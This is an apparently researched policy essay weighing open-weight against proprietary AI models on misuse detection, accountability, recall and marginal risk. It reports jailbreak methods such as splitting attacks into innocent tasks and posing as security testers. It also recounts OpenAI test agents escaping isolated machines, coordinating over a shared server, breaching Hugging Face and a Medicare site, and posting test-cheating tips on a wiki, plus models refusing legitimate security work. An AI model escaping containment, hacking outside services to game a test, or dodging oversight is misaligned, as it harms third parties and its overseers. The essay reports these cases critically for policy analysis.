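Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. One Iran-linked operation used Claude to help target US naval forces (Basu, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, so the report is useful for learning what serious offenders try but not for estimating how often they try it.

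Totals are scarce, but OpenAI (2025) counted more than 40 networks that it had disrupted and reported since February 2024, or about two a month. A network could be a few people or a large team, and the company can't know how many it missed. It said offenders mostly used AI to speed up familiar methods, not to do things they couldn't do before. The evidence from CopyCop and LameHug is similar, so this evidence doesn't suggest that closed models cause a fundamentally different kind of misuse.

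Banning an account doesn't necessarily stop the person behind it. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China or Russia, but the operators there got around this with VPNs, which hide a user's location. Someone who can do that can probably open another account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that offenders may use different models at different stages of their work. OpenAI has also reported that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasises running Chinese open-weight models locally.

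### Counting people in distress

A provider can produce some figures that nobody could produce for local models. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week.

OpenAI warned that because such conversations are rare, small differences in how it measures them can change the result a lot. If its software wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 of the other users, the count would rise by nearly 800,000. Outsiders can't check how often the software makes this mistake without seeing the conversations.

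The estimate also measures distress rather than harm that ChatGPT caused. One person might become more determined to die after a conversation, while another might decide to phone a helpline. OpenAI would have to follow up with users to tell these outcomes apart. It did test its models' responses, and found that an updated version of GPT-5 met the company's own standards in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version.

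A developer of open models can run the same tests before publishing the weights, but it can't find out how many of its users are suicidal.

### Jailbreaks of closed models

A jailbreak gets a model to ignore its safeguards. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The hackers divided the work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude they were testing security for a legitimate company. That same month, Google reported that people had got help from its Gemini models by pretending to be students in a hacking competition.

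Anthropic noticed the attack, banned the accounts and warned the organisations, although its logs did not prevent the successful break-ins. If the hackers had used an open model on their own server, each victim would have had to notice its own break-in, and perhaps nobody would have connected the incidents.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which would bypass a model's safeguards across a wide range of hacking tasks, from narrow ones, which work only in specific circumstances. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic expected somebody eventually would. It suspected that no provider could currently prevent every jailbreak, so it tried to make jailbreaks narrow or hard to develop and to catch the people using them.

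The safeguards on proprietary models can be bypassed too, but the attacker has to keep getting past them while the provider may be watching, and the provider can block a method for everyone once it finds out. Someone who removes the refusals from an open model has to do it only once.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it never planned to release. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. To measure the models' full ability, the company had reduced their refusals and left off the filters it uses for customers.

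OpenAI ran the models as agents on isolated virtual computers that had no direct internet access but could install software through a shared server. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents used flaws in that server to reach the internet, and turned the server into a message board where they exchanged tips. Some that were stuck on their tasks looked for the answers on Hugging Face. They combined login credentials that users had accidentally exposed online with previously unknown flaws in the site's software, and by 12 July had taken control of several groups of its servers.

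The agents did all this to cheat on a test. Most already had the right answer but wrongly believed that OpenAI's grading software also checked how they had found it.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that AI agents had broken into some of its internal datasets and taken several credentials. The company had found no tampering with its public models and didn't know which model the attack used. Its staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions with closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) reported that the closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

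The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished an analysis in hours that would usually take days. Because the model ran locally, the stolen credentials in the log never left the company. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its models had carried out the attack. It said that Hugging Face's staff had already stopped the activity and begun investigating with open-source models by the time it contacted them.

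Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, noted the irony of an American model attacking an American company that then relied on a Chinese model. OpenAI's models attacked during a test with reduced safeguards, not while a customer was using them, and a developer of open models could make the same mistake in its own tests. The incident therefore does not show that closed models are dangerous and open ones protect people. Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

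The incident is better evidence for the company's practical advice to have a capable model ready on one's own computers before an emergency. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to a programme for trusted defenders. That should help Hugging Face next time, but a small firm that discovers a break-in on a Saturday night may not have such access.

OpenAI was able to deactivate and encrypt the prototype and restrict researchers' access to it. But the company was slow to understand the evidence it had. One of its teams had seen agents using the message board and the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. The alert that led OpenAI to the attack came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has since increased its monitoring of its agents' written reasoning and the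 tools they use.

### How late the public finds out

Hugging Face could detect the attack itself. Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's Medicare health insurance scheme, did not notice when an OpenAI agent broke into one of its websites. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents released to the Australian parliament:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
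|---|---|
| **19 June** | An internal OpenAI agent, researching medical spending, breaks into a Medicare statistics site and retrieves public and non-public data |
| **By 12 August** | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of billions of past agent runs |
| **10 September** | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| **11 September** | Staff see the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check |
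| **19 September** | The prime minister's office hears of the breach |
| **24 September** | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public |

Albanese first said the breach happened on 18 July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), but the documents give a date a month earlier.

OpenAI contacted the agency 83 days after the breach. It may not have known about the breach for the first 54 days. Its security team had recorded what the company's agent did by 12 August, but OpenAI did not contact the agency for another 29 days. It sent its message to an inbox meant for the public, and the agency took another nine days to tell the prime minister's office.

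The damage was small. The agent had reached aggregated statistics, not anyone's medical records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). The delay would have mattered much more if the agent had reached patients' records, because those patients would have gone nearly three months without knowing they needed to protect themselves.

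OpenAI publicly disclosed another case only after outsiders exposed it. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers. The site was nearly abandoned, with about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents had used it to swap tips on cheating in their tests. The researchers could reconstruct deleted pages because the wiki kept a history of its edits. Without that public record, they would have had to rely on OpenAI for this information, as they would for anything that happened entirely on its servers.

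Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not say in its response when it had learned of the posts. The company argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents and admitted, as quoted by Gizmodo, that it was "past time" to define one. It promised a framework within weeks. A company's own rules could make disclosure more consistent, but the company would still decide which incidents qualify.

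### Who answers for the damage

When a closed model causes harm, the victim usually knows which company to blame. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. They alleged that the company's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that nobody had intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help. The records that let a provider detect harm can also be used as evidence that it failed to act.

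If he had used an open model on his own computer, no company would have flagged any messages, and his parents might have had nobody obvious to sue. The model's developer would not have known about him, and someone else might have altered the model. Someone who uses an open model for fraud or deepfakes can in principle be held responsible, but the police have to find them first.

The law is less clear when an agent does something nobody asked it to do. Computer crime laws generally require that somebody intended the unauthorised access, which may be hard to show if the agent chose the target itself. Hugging Face reported the breach of its systems to the police before learning that OpenAI's models were behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* expected the incident to raise questions about liability, although Hugging Face's chief executive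 believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Albanese said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges over the Medicare breach. The law firm Sparke Helmore has examined how Australian criminal and privacy law might apply to such cases.

Governments can still pressure a known company without a conviction. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the breach strengthened the Australian government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. X restricted Grok's image editing within weeks of a public outcry.

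### Losing access overnight

On 12 June 2026, the US government used its export control powers to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. But Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying, presumably because it couldn't quickly tell which customers were foreign. Its other models kept working.

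Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that the government had learned of a narrow jailbreak that consisted mainly of asking Fable to read a program's code and fix the flaws. The company argued that other public models could find the same flaws, so the jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a transparent legal process.

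Fable was available again to at least some customers by mid-July, when Hugging Face tried to use it. Anthropic apologised for the disruption but did not estimate what it cost customers. A translation agency could perhaps have switched to another model the same evening, but a bank that had spent months testing Fable for its fraud checks might have needed to repeat those tests on the replacement.

In its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. Such controls might make another general shutdown less likely, but they wouldn't help a customer in Germany whom the order was meant to cut off.

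Four days after the shutdown, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which no government could have withdrawn in the same way. The ability to withdraw a closed model would have been a major advantage if Fable had been as dangerous as US officials apparently feared. If they were mistaken, the shutdown interrupted a great many people's work for little benefit.

### Changes, private data and concentrated power

Providers can also change a model without asking its users. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people. That August, the company released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, although some users had built routines around the older model or become attached to it. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, but only the company could make that decision. People who run an open model can keep the version they like as long as they have working hardware.

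Monitoring reduces users' privacy. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customers' data for Fable so that it can study and respond to jailbreaks. The company acknowledges that this policy has real downsides with customers. A law firm might reasonably hesitate to upload a client's confession to such a service, even if it trusts Anthropic. Stored conversations can also become evidence in other people's legal disputes. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including deleted ones, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times. These examples show that companies hold the data, but not how many people have been harmed as a result.

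Dependence worries governments as well as customers. After the attack on Hugging Face, Australian experts said in SBS's *'Literally terrifying'* that the country needed better control of its own AI and better access to it. An open model run on Australian computers would provide some of that, but most of the leading open models come from China, and Australia would still depend on others for new versions.

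David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called the leading closed labs a "duopoly" in revenue from AI models and accused them of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted him in July, shortly after the Hugging Face incident. He also said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. Revenue is an imperfect measure of power, because millions of people can use an open model without paying its developer. Open weights let customers switch hosts, but only a few organisations can afford to train a leading model of their own.

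### Where open and closed models overlap

A hosted open model has some of the advantages and drawbacks of a closed one, since the host can monitor its customers but can also withdraw the service. Monitoring doesn't guarantee that the host will stop misuse, as Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed. Customers who lose access can use the same model elsewhere, even if the host banned them for fraud.

Closed models can also become more like open ones when providers let customers fine-tune them. In 2023, Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples. This cost less than 20 cents and made the model much more likely to comply with harmful requests. The provider still holds the altered copy, but unless it checks carefully, its customers can misuse that copy much as they could an open model.

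A closed model's abilities can also spread through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of copying Claude this way (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude misuse report*). If a developer publishes the weights of a model trained like this, anyone can use some of the closed model's abilities without the monitoring applied to the original. Distillation doesn't reproduce the original weights, so the copy may be weaker, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of its ability came from Claude.

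Weights can also leak. In early 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone posted the weights on 4chan. After that, Meta had no more control over misuse than if it had released the model publicly.

The agents behind the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches don't fit neatly into either the open or the proprietary category, because OpenAI was running them internally. Rules about which models companies may sell or publish would not have prevented those breaches. To prevent similar ones, a developer would need to contain and monitor its models from the start of training, whatever it planned to do with them afterwards.

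### The two compared

In this table, "measured" entries rest on a count, a direct test or the documented date of an event, while "argued" entries rest mainly on reasoning about how the systems work. The first column covers open models that people run locally. The measured entries don't show which kind of model does more harm overall, because the share of harm that people detect differs so much between the two.

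| | Open model run locally | Proprietary model |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can detect harm** | Victims, police and outside researchers, when it leaves a trace they can see; not the developer (argued) | The provider, which can search its logs: OpenAI reported over 40 networks in about 20 months (measured) |
| **Who can stop it** | Nobody can recall every copy: Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had over 3 million monthly downloads months after Runway removed it (measured) | The provider: Anthropic disabled two models for all customers on the day it received the order (measured) |
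| **Who is answerable** | The person who misused the model, if the police can find them; seldom the developer (argued) | A company that victims can name and sue, though its liability for what its agents do is unsettled (argued) |
| **How far one failure spreads** | Into derivatives, where it can persist after the developer has fixed the original (argued) | To every user of the service at once, but so can the repair (argued) |
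| **Who learns of it** | Anyone can test the model, but most private misuse probably stays hidden (argued) | The provider may know long before anyone else: OpenAI told Australia 83 days after the Medicare breach (measured) |
| **Harm from central control** | Little, because users can keep their own copy (argued) | Sudden loss of access (measured); dependence, loss of privacy and concentrated power (argued) |

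## Should open models be judged by the risk they add?

Nobody can total the harms from open models and from closed ones and compare them. Many researchers and officials therefore ask a narrower question about marginal risk, which is how much releasing a model's weights would add to the danger people already face. When NTIA invited comments for its 2024 report, Microsoft, Meta and Mozilla recommended judging open models this way. All three have an interest in open models, but the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on preventing epidemics, also supported the idea. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a "high-level consensus" in favour of this approach.

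People who agree that open models should be judged by the risk they add still reach opposite conclusions about which models developers should release, partly because they compare those models with different things.

### Six steps

The Johns Hopkins centre cited Kapoor and colleagues, who had published a framework for measuring marginal risk a few months before NTIA's report. They adapted it from threat modelling, in which security experts work out who might attack a computer system and how. It has six steps:

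1. **Identify the threat.** Who might misuse the model, how, and with what resources?
2. **Describe the existing risk.** How much of this harm would happen without open models?
3. **Describe the existing defences.** What already protects people, such as spam filters or criminal law?
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** What does an open model let people do that they couldn't do before, or couldn't do as easily?
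5. **Judge how hard the new risk is to defend against.** Could people adapt their defences or build new ones?
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** What would have to be true for the conclusion to hold?

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to sexual deepfakes. The threat came from individuals and online groups who wanted sexual images of celebrities or people they knew. Before open image models, people had already used Photoshop for years to make such images, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with simpler AI methods. Existing defences did little to stop people making the images, because photo-editing software ran on ordinary computers, but social networks could remove them, and the non-profit Stop NCII coordinated removals across several sites.

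Open models still made the problem of sexual deepfakes considerably worse, because people could fine-tune them to depict a particular person and share the result with anyone, whereas the makers of closed image models could block such requests. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to stop the spread of general image models that could run on a phone, and recommended acting against versions tailored to making sexual deepfakes and against the images themselves. They assumed that people would keep misusing the old models even if future ones had robust safeguards, which fits the continued popularity of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

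In February 2024, the researchers applied the same steps to software that finds security flaws and reached the opposite conclusion, that the marginal risk was low. Attackers already had automated tools for this, and when the researchers showed ChatGPT and the open Llama 2 the same faulty code, both found the flaw. A closed provider might not have stopped an attacker either, because asking a chatbot to find flaws is not necessarily misuse.

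That conclusion relied on the assumptions that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between them. It also covered only finding flaws, not building attacks that exploit them. GLM-5.3 can do both, so the 2024 result is a poor guide to the risk in 2026. Readers can use the sixth step to tell when an analysis needs repeating.

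### How earlier studies scored

Kapoor and colleagues also used the framework to score seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of the analyses incomplete. The fourth step requires evidence that open models add risk. Four studies had none, two had some, and one had enough.

| Misuse | Evidence of added risk | What the study showed or left out |
|---|---|---|
| **Personalised scam emails** | None | Did not examine whether open models could get past the protections in email services |
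| **Malicious software** | None | Did not compare open models with closed ones or with information online |
| **Disinformation** | None | Showed that models make writing cheaper, but not that the result persuades anyone or costs less to spread |
| **Biological weapons** | None | Did not compare the model's information with what is already on the internet |
| **Voice-cloning scams** | Partial | Discussed the effects of openness, with little direct comparison with closed models |
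| **Sexual deepfakes** | Partial | Linked the growth of "undressing" services to open models, but did not compare them with closed models or Photoshop |
| **Child abuse imagery** | Complete | Found that most computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion, and explained why open weights made monitoring hard |

A low score means that a study did not by itself show that open models had increased the danger, not that the study was wrong. Some of the studies were not designed to show this. The reviewers also chose only one study for each kind of misuse, and all seven appeared in 2023 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about today's models.

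Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that release or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, so they had an interest in finding the evidence weak. But they still found it strong for child abuse imagery and sexual deepfakes, and later research has mostly supported them.

### The argument for asking what a model adds

A man uses Qwen to write adverts for flats that don't exist, and five people lose their deposits. If he would otherwise have copied a genuine advert, they would have lost their money anyway. Banning Qwen would then have saved none of them and would have taken a useful tool away from its other users, so blaming Qwen for the whole loss overstates the benefit of a ban.

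This is the best argument for judging open models by marginal risk. NTIA similarly argued, on grounds of fairness, that governments should not restrict open models more than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. In an August letter on open weights, Microsoft (2026) asks for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warns against assuming that closed systems are safer. Microsoft earns money from hosting open models, but its argument can be judged on its merits.

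Looking at marginal risk can also lead to better remedies. A spam filter can catch a scam email whether it came from an open model, a closed one or a person. If the filter works, improving it may protect more people than restricting one of the many tools for writing scam emails.

To judge open models by the risk they add, people need to know what would have happened without them, which is hard to find out. The argument for this standard clarifies what to measure, but people still have to collect the data.

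### What should people compare an open model with?

How much risk a model adds often depends on the baseline, the alternative a tester compares it with. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes a test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss before releasing it. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model and about the same as the open models DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. Against either baseline, releasing it seemed to add little risk. But the best models in the test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so if the baseline is a novice with only a search engine, gpt-oss might have added a great deal.

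NTIA's definition of marginal risk uses three baselines at once. A risk counts only if:

- it is greater with open weights than with closed ones
- it is greater than the risk from less capable AI models and from other technology, such as search engines
- it comes from future releases and goes beyond the risk from open models that people can already download.

Judging an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds, is a demanding test. If an open model and a closed one were equally dangerous, the open model's marginal risk would be zero, however dangerous both were. NTIA recognised this problem and warned that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to release another.

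The right baseline probably depends on who is deciding. A developer releasing one model can't withdraw its rivals' models, so it makes sense to compare its own with what is already available. A government writing a rule for all future open models can affect many releases, so it should compare a world with those releases to one without them. Otherwise each developer can correctly point out that its rivals have already released something just as dangerous, even though together they have created the whole risk.

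Governments can also change the baseline. After the US order in June 2026 led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the best closed models that hackers could use were less capable, so an open model of any given ability would have added more risk. *Lawfare* described Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 soon afterwards as the market's reply. But the order probably changed the baseline only a little, because Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models were still available.

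### How small additions build up

If each new open model raised the total risk by 5%, the risk after 20 releases would be about 2.65 times its starting level (1.05²⁰). A regulator who blocked only models that added more than 10% would have approved all 20. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial increase in the total.

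The risk doesn't have to grow this way. Many releases replace an older model without making anything new possible, and defences may improve in the meantime. If defenders removed 5% of the risk after each of the 20 releases, the total would end up about 5% lower than it started. Tse and colleagues argue that open models can help defenders work faster by giving them the same tools as attackers. The total then rises or falls depending on whether defences improve faster than the models and the people misusing them.

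A regulator could deal with the problem by comparing each new model both with the last one and with a fixed baseline, say the models available in January 2025. Tse and colleagues recommend something similar, a periodic review of whether the cumulative trend has changed what developers should release. But if the review finds that the total risk is already too high, nobody can recall the models that raised it. The limit would have to take effect before the total reached that point.

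### Are the closed model's safeguards part of the comparison?

If an open model and a closed one can answer the same dangerous questions, a test of ability will show no difference between them. But the public can use the closed model only through the provider's safeguards. Suppose those safeguards stop 90 of 100 harmful requests, and people have removed the open model's safeguards completely. Then 10 requests would succeed with the closed model and all 100 with the open one. If the closed model's safeguards stopped only 20 requests, 80 would succeed, and the difference between the models would be much smaller.

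The February 2026 post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* applies this objection to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei proposed several defences against AI misuse, including trained guardrails, filters for dangerous answers and keeping dangerous people away from powerful models. The post argues that nearly all of these defences depend on those people not having the models' weights.

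Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, had earlier given the post's author a possible answer, which was that much more powerful closed systems would probably detect anyone who tried to build a biological weapon with an open model. The author doubts that closed models are far enough ahead to do this in time, and points out that it might require worldwide surveillance. Even so, the author does not support regulating open-source AI today and wants people to use the remaining time to look for alternatives.

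Kapoor and colleagues rightly warn against taking a closed model's safeguards for granted. Jailbreaks and fine-tuning services can defeat them, so comparisons with open models should account for how well the safeguards work in practice. Anthropic did part of this when it tested GLM-5.3, by trying the same simple bypass methods on Claude. For a full comparison, testers would also need to know how often real customers get past the safeguards, and the providers have most of that information.

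### Benefits need the same test

A test that leaves out harm people would suffer anyway should also leave out benefits they would enjoy anyway. A clinic that summarises patients' records on its own computer gains privacy from using an open model. But if it is already happily using last year's model, a new release adds only what the new model does better. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company benefited from having GLM-5.2, but nobody has shown whether an older open model would have been enough.

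NTIA applied its three conditions to benefits as well as risks, but the evidence on benefits isn't much better than the evidence on harm. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that the size of the economic benefits was largely undocumented and asked competition regulators to measure them. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) had to rely on studies of related subjects, including one that estimated that open science is worth €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy. That estimate may suggest that openness is valuable in general, but it is almost no help in working out the value of one more chatbot.

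Some benefits are also hard to predict, and a narrow comparison of test scores would miss them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* discusses harnesses, the software that connects a model to the tools it needs for a job. A closed provider will build only a few for its own models, but anyone can build one for an open model. Somebody might build one that no large company would have thought of, such as a harness for checking old church accounts.

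Kapoor and colleagues say their six-step framework is not a complete method for deciding whether to release a model. It doesn't weigh benefits against risks or account for what is lost by *not* releasing one, and it can't assess dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

### What to do when nobody can count the harm

Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model would bring $1 billion in benefits but might lead to a disaster costing $50 billion. On average, the release would do more good than harm if the chance of disaster were below 2%. If experts can say only that the chance is somewhere between 0.5% and 5%, neither supporters nor opponents of the release can prove their case, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof.

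In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to monitor the risks and be ready to act if the evidence changed. This preserved the benefits of open models while officials learned more. But NTIA admitted that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after the dangerous models were public. Monitoring works best when early problems are small and a government can respond before larger ones follow.

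US policy has changed several times since then but has mostly continued to leave open weights unrestricted. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, an export rule from January 2025 covered the weights of some closed models but not open ones, and the government began to withdraw it that May. In August 2026, the White House showed AI companies a plan for voluntary checks of new models' hacking abilities. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that the plan would not cover open models. The White House had not published the plan. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) added that officials might review open models later if their abilities improved sharply.

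Chinese open models may face pressure that has more to do with competition than with the marginal risk of any release. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote in July that the US government seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on a trade blacklist to protect investment in American models.

### Setting a lower threshold for open release

Tse and colleagues, writing for Concordia AI and Z.ai in November 2026, argue that developers should treat a model as dangerous at a lower level of ability if they plan to publish its weights. Monitoring and account bans reduce the risk of a closed model, whereas an open release reaches everyone at once, including skilled teams that can share altered copies with people who couldn't have made them.

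For this reason, they want developers to test the most dangerous version that somebody could make from the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The developer would then place the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable, even from uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned copies, so the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with extra protection, so the developer releases the model in stages, limits it to vetted researchers or offers it through a hosted service.
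- **Red:** the model has crossed a line that the framework treats as unacceptable, so the developer suspends the release.

The amount of testing also depends on how the model compares with the best closed ones. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only lighter checks. As closed models improve, an open model could therefore fall into the lighter category without becoming any less dangerous. The red lines should prevent the worst results because they don't change when a competitor releases a better model.

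The framework does not specify how much lower the threshold should be. Under it, developers should make an overall judgement and also consider how well a society could cope with the damage, so Z.ai would have a good deal of freedom in judging its own models. Still, it is significant that a company whose business depends on open models has accepted a stricter standard for them, and its staged release of GLM-5.3 was at least a partial example of applying it.

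Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, go further and would allow an open release only if the developer had credible evidence that it could manage the risks. Most models might still qualify. Developers could share the strongest models with vetted researchers, as UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists, or keep them on a protected server where researchers could experiment without downloading the weights.

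They are particularly critical of leaving these decisions to each company. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published an open model that scored higher on a set of general tests. The comparison is imperfect because general ability isn't the same as knowledge of weapons. But one company's caution achieves less if another can publish a similar model without comparable checks. In a later article, Özcan and colleagues wrote that without substantial progress, each new open model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public".

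The weakness of their approach is that safety is hard to demonstrate. Researchers have not yet developed safeguards that reliably survive fine-tuning, so a strict evaluator might never approve a very capable model. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may have to stay closed to most of the world.

### Restricting strong models, or releasing more of them

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models*, published by Tech Policy Press, opposes a general ban but wants open models to have the same duties as closed ones. The government could outlaw models that fail a safety assessment. People often object that only criminals would then have the banned models. The article replies that governments ban guns anyway, and that criminals would need somewhere to download or run the weights. A US ban could reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies.

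This reply is stronger for large models than for small ones. Few people can run the largest models without renting a server, so a ban on hosting them would be a real obstacle. A ban would do much less to restrict a small model that fits on a laptop and has already been copied by thousands of people. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

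*Responsibility follows control*, a blog post from July 2026, reports that critics had accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open models. Amodei denied this, saying that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good and that he wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or proprietary. More than 230 companies and organisations had signed an industry letter defending open weights. The post, which strongly supports open models, says the two sides mostly agree that open weights can be risky, but disagree about when the risk justifies a restriction and whether restrictions would mainly give more power to the largest AI companies.

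Others want the United States to release more open models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the government should make safer open models a national priority, because otherwise it will leave open models to China. If many people are going to use an open model anyway, a safer one could reduce total risk by replacing a less safe one. That could help the clinic and the school, which have no reason to prefer the less safe model, but it would not help with fraudsters, who do have a reason to prefer it.

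The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving the leading US companies the permission they want to cooperate against theft and other security threats without breaking competition law. In return, they would have to publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. So even some people who want more releases accept that a developer shouldn't be the only judge of its own model. Brookings opposes a ban on Chinese open models, arguing that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation.

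### Rules in Europe and China

The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some of its duties, but the exemption doesn't fully cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. According to Tse and colleagues, developers of these models must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. Someone who significantly changes a model's abilities or risks can become responsible for it as a provider. Özcan and colleagues explain that the Act's Code of Practice emphasises safeguards and documentation before release because developers can't easily monitor open models afterwards.

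In July, Uren wrote that China was considering export restrictions that would include open weights. The October draft rules covered 23 AI technologies but were less strict on open models than his report had suggested. AsiaOne reported that the rules would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases and simplify licensing for other open-source exports. One stated aim was to prevent misuse, but the rules control exports and don't require developers to show that a model adds little risk.

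### Who has the burden of proof?

| Position | What should happen while the evidence is uncertain | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| **NTIA, 2024** | Monitor open models without restricting them | Supporters of restrictions must show that open weights add serious risk |
| **Microsoft** | Encourage open releases and respond to demonstrated harms | Supporters of restrictions must show real harm |
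| **Manhattan Institute** | Publish US models on a regular schedule | Each model must pass an independent evaluation |
| **EU AI Act** | Exempt most open models from some duties | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the risks |
| **Tse and colleagues** | Publish low-risk models and restrict or delay others | Developers must show that even altered copies are acceptably safe |
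| **Özcan and colleagues** | Open models only as far as the evidence of safety allows | Developers must show that they can manage the risks |
| **Tech Policy Press** | Apply the same duties to open and closed models | Developers must pass a safety assessment or face a ban |

The burden of proof doesn't have to be the same for every harm. *Astral Codex Ten* argues that people can afford to wait and see with hacking, because governments would step in after a few expensive disasters, long before the internet collapsed. The post describes bioterrorism as scarier, though somewhat less so because most bioterrorists have been incompetent. By this reasoning, supporters of restrictions should bear the burden when the first failures would be limited and visible, and developers should bear it when a single failure could kill a great many people. But developers release one set of weights for every purpose,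 so a model that seems safe enough to release when judged on hacking may also contain a good deal of knowledge about biology. A government that changed its mind after the first disaster could restrict only later models.
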